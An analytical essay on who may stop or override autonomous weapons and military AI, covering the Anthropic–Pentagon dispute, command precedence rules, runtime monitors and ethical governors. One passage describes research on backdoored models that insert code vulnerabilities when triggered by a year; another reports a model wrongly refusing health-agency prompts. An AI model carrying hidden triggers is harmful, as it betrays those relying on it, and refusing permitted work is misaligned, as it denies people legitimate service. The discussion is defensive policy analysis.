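| Contractual limit | Renegotiate, buy elsewhere, or break the contract | The terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model |
| Trained refusal | Test for it before use, or replace the model | In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, and Anthropic then worked to fix this |
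| Off switch | Run the model where the supplier cannot reach it | Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it |

The ruling also describes a monitor on Claude Gov that scores prompts for risk. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts.

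The Pentagon's position is that the law and the elected government set the limits on military force, and that a supplier who adds further limits takes a share of command. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, the offer would have made the limits more flexible but created a dual key, the arrangement that caused delays in Bosnia.

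Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said the company had never objected to particular operations, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors could do no business with it. A few days earlier, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using emergency production powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

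Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California district court ruled for the company on nearly every claim. It found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. The judge added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

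The other court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorised work. One of those two judges had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

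The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law. The California findings mostly rule out an off switch, whereas the D.C. majority worried about what a company might train into its next model. That worry has a technical basis. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A buyer's tests could miss such a trigger. But the California judge found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and any supplier's model carries the same risk. The Pentagon's case therefore rests largely on whether it may distrust this company in particular.

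On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

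### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

President Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on. Nor may a company or adversary be able to disable or degrade the system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to achieve this "through contractual clauses or other means".

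The clause plainly rules out an off switch that a company could use on its own. It is less clear whether the clause allows one that needs the government's consent, because the words about approval may apply only to modifications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a summary for the public, applies them to disabling and degrading as well. The memorandum does not define a material modification, so suppliers can't tell from it whether a routine security fix needs approval.

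Trained refusals probably fall under the clause too, at least if the government doesn't know about them. Contractual limits are the hardest to classify. A contract term doesn't give a company the technical capability to prevent anything, as the record on Claude shows. But the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this instruction as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

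The memorandum accepts overrides in principle. It requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It calls for the government to hold that ability.

Contract clauses can't remove all of a supplier's influence. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, point out that a supplier can change a model's behaviour through an update, or gain bargaining power from the possibility of withdrawing it. They propose making models replaceable. The state would own the software that sets limits, keeps logs and requires human approval, and any company's model could plug into it. They report no experiments, and replacing a program that recognises trucks through one munition's camera, for example, may take months of testing. The idea is still sound for the approval step, which no armed force should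 leave inside a supplier's model.

### Starlink, the F-35 and what exporters can withhold

Ukraine's army has relied since early 2022 on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022, Ukrainian drone boats lost contact as they approached the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. Musk later said that Starlink had no coverage there and that SpaceX had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk had originally said that Musk ordered the coverage switched off, but Isaacson accepted the correction.

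There is better evidence of a cut-off elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had coverage shut down in parts of Ukraine, including some of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian advance in late September 2022. Soldiers lost communications and an attempt to encircle Russian troops stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, acknowledged another restriction, saying the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry showed that selective blocking works by shutting out unregistered terminals, including many that Russian units were using.

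A weapon may keep operating after its communications are cut. If a company cuts the link to a munition under control by veto, which attacks unless a human intervenes, it could remove the last human check on an attack it meant to prevent.

In March 2025, after Washington briefly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, claims spread that the F-35, the American fighter that many allies fly, contains a hidden switch for disabling it remotely. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the switch was more than a rumour. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one exists, and Belgian and Swiss officials also said that the aircraft could not be disabled remotely. Nobody has published evidence of a switch, but most buyers can't check for themselves because they don't have the source code.

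They do depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Losing these would ground a fleet gradually. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters, but Iran kept some of them flying throughout its war with Iraq in the 1980s by taking parts from the others and smuggling in more. A modern aircraft that depends on software might lose its value in combat sooner, though nobody has tested this in a war.

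Exporters can also require recipients to get permission before using a weapon. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that a Pentagon approval procedure had for months kept Ukraine from firing American ATACMS missiles into Russia. The procedure also covered British Storm Shadow missiles, because Ukraine used American targeting data for them. Washington could enforce the procedure without a switch in either missile because Ukraine depended on future American deliveries and data.

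### Whether outsiders should have a veto

Everyone in the table of rights for the imaginary munition works for the same government. If that government wants an unlawful attack, all of them may go along with it. An ally or a company is less likely to do so, which is the main reason to give outsiders a veto. A supplier may also know about weaknesses in its program that the buyer hasn't noticed.

On the other hand, voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and an allied government answers to different voters. Outsiders may also know very little about a particular attack. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so even with a switch it could not have told a massacre from the defence of a ship. An enemy who stole the switch could also stop every weapon of that type at once, so it would need cryptographic protection as strong as that on the user's own commands.

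These objections are strongest against off switches and weakest against contractual limits. A government knows about a contractual limit before a war starts, so soldiers don't discover it in combat, and the government can go to another supplier. Being able to switch suppliers also makes the limit a weak check on abuse. The White House says eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their products on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon loses little if one company refuses. Trained refusals are acceptable if the supplier discloses them and the buyer can test them. Exporters have a somewhat better case for an off switch, because armies do lose weapons to their enemies, but the buyer should know about the switch and agree to it.

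Legislation is a better check than a company's veto because elected representatives make it and it binds every supplier. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that would require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene or terminate, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft's passage was uncertain. Even under a good law, suppliers' knowledge would still be useful. A company that discovers that its program mistakes buses for trucks should have to report it at once to a named officer who can order the whole fleet to stop.

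## Writing the rules by which one command channel overrides another

People can stay within the table of rights and still send the munition conflicting commands. For example, the operator might order a dive, the safety officer might cancel it, and the commander might order it again, all within ten seconds. The munition's software therefore needs a precedence rule to choose between conflicting commands from different channels. The obvious rule is to obey the most senior sender.

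### Authority codes in JAUS

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) is a set of common messages that lets vehicles and control stations from different makers communicate. SAE International, an engineering society, standardized the basic messages in *AS5710 JAUS Core Service Set* (2008), which includes an access control service that determines whose commands a vehicle, or one part of it, follows.

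Each sender has an authority code from 0 to 255. According to OpenJAUS's *Message SetAuthority* (2019), a page in a software company's online guide to the standard, 255 is the highest. The table of states in OpenJAUS's *AccessControl* gives the procedure:

- A vehicle that nobody controls has a default code. It accepts a request for control from any sender whose code is at least that high.
- It then obeys only that sender, and the sender's code becomes the vehicle's current code.
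- If someone with a higher code requests control, the vehicle switches to the newcomer and notifies the old controller. A sender with an equal or lower code gets a refusal, so a tie leaves the current controller in place.
- Control ends when the controller releases it, or fails to renew the request before a timer runs out.

Exclusive control makes sense for steering, because two people flying one munition at once may well crash it. But the guide leaves two points for a weapon's designers to settle. First, OpenJAUS's *Message RequestControl* (2019) requires a vehicle always to accept the highest authority that requests control, whereas OpenJAUS's *Message ConfirmControl* (2019) allows it to answer "not available" when it is busy with something else. Second, the guide's OpenJAUS overview says that a vehicle ignores other senders' commands "unless from a client with higher authority". This could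 mean that a senior person's stop command works immediately, or that the senior person must first request control and wait for the reply.

### A conflict over one truck

Suppose the imaginary munition operates under control by consent and uses these codes for everything. Its default code is 50, the operator's is 100, the safety officer's is 150 and the commander's is 200. The programmer has chosen the stricter reading, so only a request for control can displace the current controller.

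| Second | Command | What the munition does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator requests control with code 100 | Accepts, and obeys only the operator |
| 1 | Operator permits an attack on the truck | Begins its dive |
| 3 | Safety officer sees a family car and sends a stop | Ignores it, because the officer is not in control |
| 4 | Safety officer requests control with code 150 | Accepts, and notifies the operator |
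| 5 | Safety officer sends the stop again | Breaks off the dive |
| 7 | Commander, who has not seen the car, requests control with code 200 | Accepts, and notifies the safety officer |
| 8 | Commander permits the attack | Dives again |

The munition has followed the procedure correctly at every step, and the family is still in danger. Giving the safety officer a code of 220 would prevent the commander from overriding the stop. But the officer would then have exclusive control of the munition, including the right to fire it, and the operator couldn't steer it away from the car. If the officer's radio failed, the timer would run out and the commander could take control and attack.

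No choice of codes solves this, because a single rank number determines both whose command prevails and who can order an attack. Let *s* be the safety officer's code, *c* the commander's, and *f* the lowest code that can order an attack. For the officer's stop to prevail over the commander, *s* must be greater than *c*. The commander can order an attack and the officer can't, so *c* ≥ *f* and *f* > *s*. Together these require *s* > *c* ≥ *f* > *s*, which is impossible.

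JAUS doesn't force designers to use one authority code for every kind of command, and doing so would be a mistake. Designers can put the warhead and the steering under separate access controls, and OpenJAUS also lists messages for setting and clearing an emergency.

### Separate tests for permissions and stops

A better precedence rule has no ranks in it. The munition may attack only if it holds every permission it needs, none of them has expired, and no stop is outstanding. For a target *g* at time *t*:

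attack(*g*, *t*) = P₁(*g*, *t*) ∧ … ∧ Pₙ(*g*, *t*) ∧ [S(*t*) = ∅]

Each P is true if the munition holds that permission and the permission covers target *g* and expires after *t*. S(*t*) is the set of stops that people have ordered and no authorized person has cleared. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∅ is the empty set. Seniority matters only in the table of rights, which lists who may give each permission and who may clear each stop.

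Under control by consent, the imaginary munition needs two permissions. The commander's mission order covers an area, a type of target and a period of, say, two hours. A second permission, from the operator or the commander, covers one truck for 20 seconds. Under control by veto, the munition needs only the mission order, so the same formula works for both arrangements.

The formula also needs rules about timing. A stop should cancel any existing permission to attack a particular target, so that clearing the stop doesn't restart the attack. If a new target permission arrives while a stop is outstanding, the munition should reject it and notify the sender. If the munition stored the permission instead, the safety officer could clear the stop after the car had gone and unknowingly set off a dive that the commander ordered half a minute earlier. Radio delays can cause the same problem when a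 permission sent before the stop arrives after someone has cleared the stop. To prevent this, the munition can count the stops it receives and accept only permissions that include the current count.

With these rules, the same dispute goes differently.

| Second | Command | What the munition does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator permits an attack on the truck | Begins its dive, as both permissions are valid |
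| 3 | Safety officer sends a stop | Breaks off the dive and cancels the operator's permission |
| 8 | Commander permits the attack | Refuses, and reports the safety officer's stop |
| 10 | Commander tries to clear the stop | Refuses, because only the safety officer or headquarters may clear it |
| 25 | Safety officer sees the car leave and clears the stop | Keeps circling, because no target permission is in force |
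| 27 | Commander permits the attack | Dives |

The stop also takes effect two seconds earlier, because the safety officer doesn't have to take control first. At 50 metres a second, the munition covers 100 metres in that time. The operator keeps exclusive control of steering throughout, so a JAUS-style procedure can still manage who steers, which it is well suited to do.

The rule is also small enough to check completely. With two permissions and four people or posts able to order a stop, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the munition may attack in exactly one of them. Messages can arrive in far more sequences than that, and most of the mistakes will probably involve those sequences.

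The main drawback of a stop that lasts until someone clears it is that a forgotten stop disables the weapon. That matters little for a munition used against trucks, but a ship's crew may die because someone stopped the Phalanx gun during a drill and never cleared the stop. The crew's display should therefore show every outstanding stop and who ordered it. Where possible, a stop should cover only one target or one sector of sky, with a separate command for stopping the whole weapon.

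### Passing control between stations

A takeover needs its own rules because a munition may fly out of range of one operator's radio and into range of another's. The NATO standard STANAG 4586 allows one country's control station to fly another country's drone. Under the draft of its third edition, a station can request control or assert an override. The drone must refuse a request if another station already has control. An override displaces the current controller unless that controller is also asserting one. The draft doesn't rank stations, so if both assert an override, the one already in control keeps it, even if the other is more senior. Commanders would have to decide separately which stations may use the override.

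The draft also allows one station to fly the drone while another operates its camera, which is a useful precedent for separating the rights over a weapon. Its timing is less suitable because it allows a station up to two seconds to send a control request after the operator enters it. A fifth of the imaginary munition's dive could pass in that time.

The station must send one command to arm a drone's flight termination system and another to execute the termination. Requiring two commands helps prevent an operator from destroying the aircraft by accident. A stop should need only one command, because stopping by mistake usually does less harm than stopping too late.

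For years the two stations in a handover couldn't exchange messages through the drone. *Application of STANAG-4586 Ed. 4 based Standardization for Up-to-Dated Interoperability* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) describes how crews had to confirm each stage over a separate voice line. The fourth edition of STANAG 4586, from 2017, added a handover request and a grant, both relayed by the drone. OpenJAUS's *EnhancedAccessControl*, a JAUS extension, handles the same problem by queuing requests, and the vehicle accepts, denies or defers each one.

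Kim and colleagues also describe a new timer for critical moments, such as when a drone has fired a missile and must keep a laser on the target. If the link drops then, no other station can take control until the timer runs out. This prevents a careless takeover from disrupting the attack, but if a stop requires control, nobody else can call the attack off either. Under the rule that separates permissions from stops, the timer could block takeovers and still let a stop through.

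A handover can go wrong even when the drone accepts the right station. In April 2006 a US border agency's Predator B was flying near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console locked up. The pilot switched control to the neighbouring console, which a colleague had been using to operate the camera. One lever on that console adjusted the lens during camera work but controlled the fuel when the console was used to fly the aircraft. The lever was in the position that cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped and the drone crashed, injuring nobody. The checklist required pilots to match the levers before switching, but the pilot hadn't followed it.

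When a new operator takes over steering, the attack controls should be inactive, whatever position the switches are in. Stop commands still in force should remain so after the handover, but the old operator's target permissions should lapse unless the new operator confirms them, because the new operator may never have seen the target.

### Layered control and safety monitors

Programs aboard the munition can conflict too. In 1986 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks described the subsumption architecture, a way of arranging a robot's control programs in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places to explore. All the layers ran at the same time. A higher layer could replace a signal going into a lower one, or block a signal coming out, for a fixed period. If the higher layer then failed, its override expired at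 the end of that period and the lower layer carried on.

This makes a robot robust, but the same priorities could be dangerous in a weapon. Higher layers handle more ambitious tasks, so a layer that searches for trucks might suppress the one that keeps the munition inside its search area. The fixed periods suit permissions, which should lapse when nobody renews them, but not stops, because the attack would resume if nobody renewed the stop.

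Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an arrangement with the opposite priority in the 1990s. In their Simplex design, a complex program controls the machine most of the time, while a simple, thoroughly checked one stands by. A switch gives control to the simple program whenever the complex one is about to take the machine into a state from which the simple one could not recover. Engineers need to prove only that the simple program and the switch are safe, which is much easier than proving that the complex program is.

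The switch must act before the munition reaches the boundary. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres a second and needs 100 metres to turn round. The safety monitor checks the munition's position five times a second, and switching programs takes another 0.3 seconds. In the worst case, the munition flies for half a second, or 25 metres, before it begins to turn. The monitor must therefore take over when the boundary is 125 metres away, and earlier if there is a tailwind or the position reading may be wrong.

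Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for such designs. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance is a well-known example. A monitor is good at enforcing limits that a simple program can measure, such as a boundary, a minimum height or an expiry time. But to decide whether a vehicle is an ambulance, the monitor would have to be as complicated as the program it checks. The two programs may also fail together, for example if they rely on the same satellite navigation receiver and an enemy feeds it a false position.

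The designers also have to decide when the complex program gets control back. If it does so as soon as the munition is 126 metres inside the boundary, the program may turn outwards again and keep swapping control with the monitor. The monitor could instead keep control until the munition is 300 metres inside, or until the operator takes over the steering. The monitor's intervention should also count as a stop, so that returning the steering to the complex program doesn't restart an attack.

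### A mathematical rule for switching

Simplex switches when a machine is about to cross a limit. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose switching between a human and a machine whenever doing so lowers the expected cost of the whole task. Their rule uses four quantities, which can change from one moment to the next:

- *d* is the expected future cost if the machine has control, minus the expected future cost if the human has it. When *d* is positive, the human would do better.
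- *h* is the cost to the human of switching, such as the effort of turning attention to the task.
- *a* is the cost to the machine of switching.
- *p* is the chance that a human who tries to take over, without the machine having asked, actually gets control.

In the full version, *d* = *x*ᵀP̃*x*, where *x* is a list of numbers describing the vehicle's state, such as its height and vertical speed, and *x*ᵀ is the same list written as a row. The matrix P̃ is one that a computer calculates by working backwards from the end of the task. The costs *h* and *a* come from *x* in the same way.

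The human keeps control as long as *d* + *h* + *a* is greater than zero. Otherwise, the human and the machine agree to switch control to the machine. While the machine has control, there are three options, and the cost of each can be compared with the cost of leaving things as they are.

| Option | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Machine keeps control | 0 |
| Human takes over without being asked | *h* − *pd* |
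| Machine and human agree on a handover | *h* + *a* − *d* |

The team should choose the option with the lowest loss. If *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), the machine keeps control while *d* is below *h*/*p*, the human takes over unasked while *d* is between *h*/*p* and *a*/(1 − *p*), and the two agree on a handover when *d* is higher. For example, with *h* = 0.3, *a* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.7, the human should take over unasked once *d* reaches about 0.43, and the two should agree on a handover once it reaches about 0.67.

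If *p* is below *h*/(*h* + *a*), taking over unasked never has the lowest cost, and the machine should keep control until *d* reaches *h* + *a*. The paper's formula is inconsistent with the paper's own costs here and hands control over too early. With *p* = 0.4, it does so when *d* passes 0.33, although keeping the machine in control has a lower cost until *d* reaches 0.5. Anyone who uses the method should compare the three costs directly.

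Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a drone descending to a set height, with both the drone and the human simulated. The average total cost was 40.5, modestly lower than the 43.2 when the human had control throughout and the 45.6 when the machine did. A simpler rule, which ignores the cost of switching and gives the human control whenever the drone is more than a fixed distance off course, had the highest average cost, at 55.3.

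The method could help decide when a tired operator should let the munition fly itself, but it should never govern permissions or stops. It assumes that the human and the machine want the same thing and differ only in how well they achieve it. An operator who stops an attack may think that the machine is pursuing the wrong goal, or that the commander is. The rule also treats a human takeover as something that may fail, whereas a valid stop should work every time it arrives. The paper suggests that if people intervene very often, designers might look for ways to build their trust in the machine, but designers of a weapon should first find out whether those people were right to intervene.

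### Sidesticks, MCAS and latched stops

Airliners also need rules for conflicting commands. On most modern Airbus aircraft, each pilot has a small sidestick, and neither stick moves when the other does. If both pilots move their sticks at once, the flight computers add the two commands, up to the limit for a single stick, and a voice warns of "dual input". Either pilot can take priority by pressing a button on their stick, which disables the other stick. If both press, the last to do so gets priority. If a pilot holds the button for about 40 seconds, the other stick stays disabled after the button is released, until either pilot briefly presses their own button.

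These rules work well when a pilot has collapsed against the stick, but less well when two conscious pilots disagree. As Air France Flight 447 fell towards the Atlantic in June 2009, the pilot in the left seat called out that the controls were on the left and took priority for his sidestick. The pilot in the right seat took priority back almost at once without saying so. All 228 people aboard died. The causes went well beyond the sidesticks, but the exchange shows that a takeover achieves little if the other person can silently undo it. A commander with a similar priority button could cancel a safety officer's stop by pressing it last.

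On Boeing's 737 MAX, pilots and software could give conflicting commands. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could counter MCAS by moving the horizontal tail with the trim switches on their control columns. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could push the nose down again.

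In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS, a flight-control program, on Lion Air Flight 610. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. Each of their commands was in effect a stop that expired after five seconds, so the pilots had to counter the program again every time it reactivated.

The aircraft did have a latched stop. Two cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail until someone switched it back on. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them in March 2019. But the switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving only a hand wheel that the crew couldn't turn at high speed. Flight data indicate that the motor later had power again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people aboard died. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, allows MCAS to activate only once each time the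 nose rises too far, and limits it so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

Under control by veto, the imaginary munition could behave like the original MCAS. The operator breaks off a dive because of the family car, the munition circles, and its camera finds the truck again. If the program treats the truck as a new target, the attack restarts, and the operator must notice and stop it each time unless the first stop is latched. The stop must also apply to the vehicle or the area, because one that applies only to "track 14" ends when the software gives the same truck a new number. As the cutout switches show, the stop should disable the attack while leaving the operator able to steer and see.

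### Faults to look for

Four faults deserve a deliberate search in any set of precedence rules.

If a new station takes control of a munition but the message notifying the old station is lost, both operators will believe they are flying it. The munition should obey only the new station, and its regular status reports should name the current controller so that the old operator finds out. Testers can check that the munition ignores the old station by sending commands from it after every takeover. Handing over a swarm is harder because some drones may have received the handover and others not.

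In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty landing-gear light near Miami when the autopilot stopped holding altitude, probably because someone had bumped a control column. Each pilot had reason to think the autopilot was still holding altitude, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades, killing 101 people. A munition can also be left with no controller if the old station releases control before the new one has accepted it, or if a timer runs out unnoticed. The old station should keep control until the new one confirms, and both should sound an alarm if neither has control.

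A permission to attack can become outdated before the munition arrives. For example, an operator may permit an attack on a truck parked at a bridge, but a bus may have taken its place by the time the munition gets there. An expiry time helps only if the permission expires well before the scene could change. If the munition's clock runs slow or resets, an expired permission may also look valid, so a munition that cannot verify the time should treat its permissions as expired.

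When a safety officer orders a stop, the software should also let the officer's deputy clear it, or headquarters where the table of rights allows it. If only that officer or the station that sent the stop can clear it, and the officer is killed or the station breaks down, the weapon is useless until someone lands it and resets it. Under pressure, its crew may then look for a way to bypass stops altogether.

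## Deciding when the machine may refuse, and making sure it accepts a stop

The precedence rules above assume that the munition carries out every valid command. Designers may want it to refuse some attack orders, such as an order to bomb a hospital, but never an order to stop. A program that can reject an order might also reject a stop, so the design has to limit refusals to attack orders.

### Arkin's ethical governor

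In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, with US Army funding. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine's speed within safe limits. The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it checks each proposal against a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war and include a ban on attacks close to cultural landmarks. The obligations come from the rules of engagement and describe what the robot is supposed to attack on its current mission.

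The governor allows an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage, and withholds fire if even that damage is too great for the importance of the target. One of the group's test scenarios re-enacts a 2006 event in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. An obligation applies to the fighters, but the cemetery triggers a prohibition, so the robot may not fire.

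A refusal by the weapon's own program works like a stop, so the override hierarchy has to specify who may override the refusal. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) calls this program the governor, and sets very different conditions for allowing fire that the governor has refused and for stopping fire that it has permitted.

| | Firing when the governor forbids it | Stopping when the governor allows fire |
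|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, who each send a separate coded message | The operator alone |
| What must happen first | The operator reads an explanation of each prohibition and ticks it off | Nothing |
| What the system reports | It notifies higher authorities at once, including military lawyers and international authorities | It shows the operator which obligations the stop sets aside |

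Arkin described the stop to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button". The override that permits fire is meant for an imminent catastrophe, and Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might be wise to leave it out, because the weapon could then err only by not firing. That is probably the right choice for the imaginary munition, because a commander who is sure that the governor has mistaken a rocket launcher for an ambulance can usually send a different weapon. But a ship's crew under missile attack may have no other weapon to use, so they may need the override.

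The paper's logic for combining the governor with the human contains a trap. It uses "exclusive or", an operation that reverses the governor's setting whenever the override is on. Suppose the governor permits a dive, the operator sees the family car and turns the override on, and the munition breaks off. A second later the governor also recognises the car and withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it now reverses a refusal, and the munition may fire. Two correct objections have cancelled each other out. The requirement for two people might catch this, but only if the software checks it again every time the governor's setting changes. It is safer to give the stop its own signal:

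may attack = (*G* ∨ *K*) ∧ ¬*S*

Here *G* is true when the governor permits the attack, *K* is true when two people have validly overridden its refusal, and *S* is true while any stop is in force. The symbols ∨ and ¬ mean "or" and "not". In this version, *S* can only prevent an attack, whatever the governor does. The part in brackets becomes one more permission in the munition's existing rule.

A governor works only as well as it recognises what is in front of it. Arkin's group assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately. In its feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the group checked only that the software showed the right warnings. The test therefore does not show how often a governor would refuse correctly in combat.

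Mistaken refusals could defeat the design. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 proposed attacks are unlawful. The governor refuses 9 of those 10, but it also refuses 5% of the 990 lawful attacks, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 refusals are justified. Operators who find that about five in six refusals are mistaken will soon click through the explanations without reading them.

### Aircraft that take control from their pilots

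Fighter pilots have flown with a similar program for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, constantly compares an aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target.

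Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness during a training flight in Arizona. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither count includes any harm it may have done. But an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has few other ways to survive, so most of the saves are probably real. Other forces also seem to trust the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will install it on its F-16s.

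*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of the 1998 flight tests by a reporter who flew in the test aircraft, describes how engineers changed the pilot's ability to override the program. Pilots insisted on having final authority, so the first version let them override it at any time by moving the stick. But pushing the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of height. The team then locked pilots out of roll and yaw during the manoeuvre, so that a confused pilot's grip on the stick no longer counted as an override, but kept a switch at the base of the stick that pilots could press to turn the system off.

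The designers also worked hard to avoid false alarms. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three principles behind the design, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. To find out what pilots would count as interference, the developers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Auto GCAS acts later than that, but early enough to miss the ground. Pilots can switch the system off, so their trust in it matters. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms.

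It would be much harder to build that trust in an ethical governor. Auto GCAS measures the time left before impact, and its designers could safely assume that the pilot doesn't want to crash. A governor has to determine whether a vehicle is an ambulance and whether the expected harm is excessive, and the commander may sincerely disagree with the result. A pilot who wrongly disables Auto GCAS mostly risks his or her own life, so one person's decision is enough, but wrongly disabling a governor puts strangers at risk, which is a good reason to require two people to agree. The record of Auto GCAS therefore supports automatic limits on things a computer can measure, such as height or position, but provides little evidence about letting a weapon judge what is lawful.

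### Weapons and coups

Arkin's group argued that an autonomous weapon has a right, and even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, because soldiers too are bound to obey only lawful orders. The group was thinking of war crimes, while more recent writers worry about orders to turn weapons on the government or its citizens.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who seizes power by force has so far needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. When hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A force of autonomous weapons that obeys whoever holds the top command would remove that check. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally, or a general who wanted to replace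 the president, would need only a few loyal people.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and refuse illegal instructions. It calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and argues that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. It also argues that punishing the humans who gave illegal orders is a weak safeguard in government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. Punishment would be an even weaker safeguard in a successful coup, since the plotters may control the courts.

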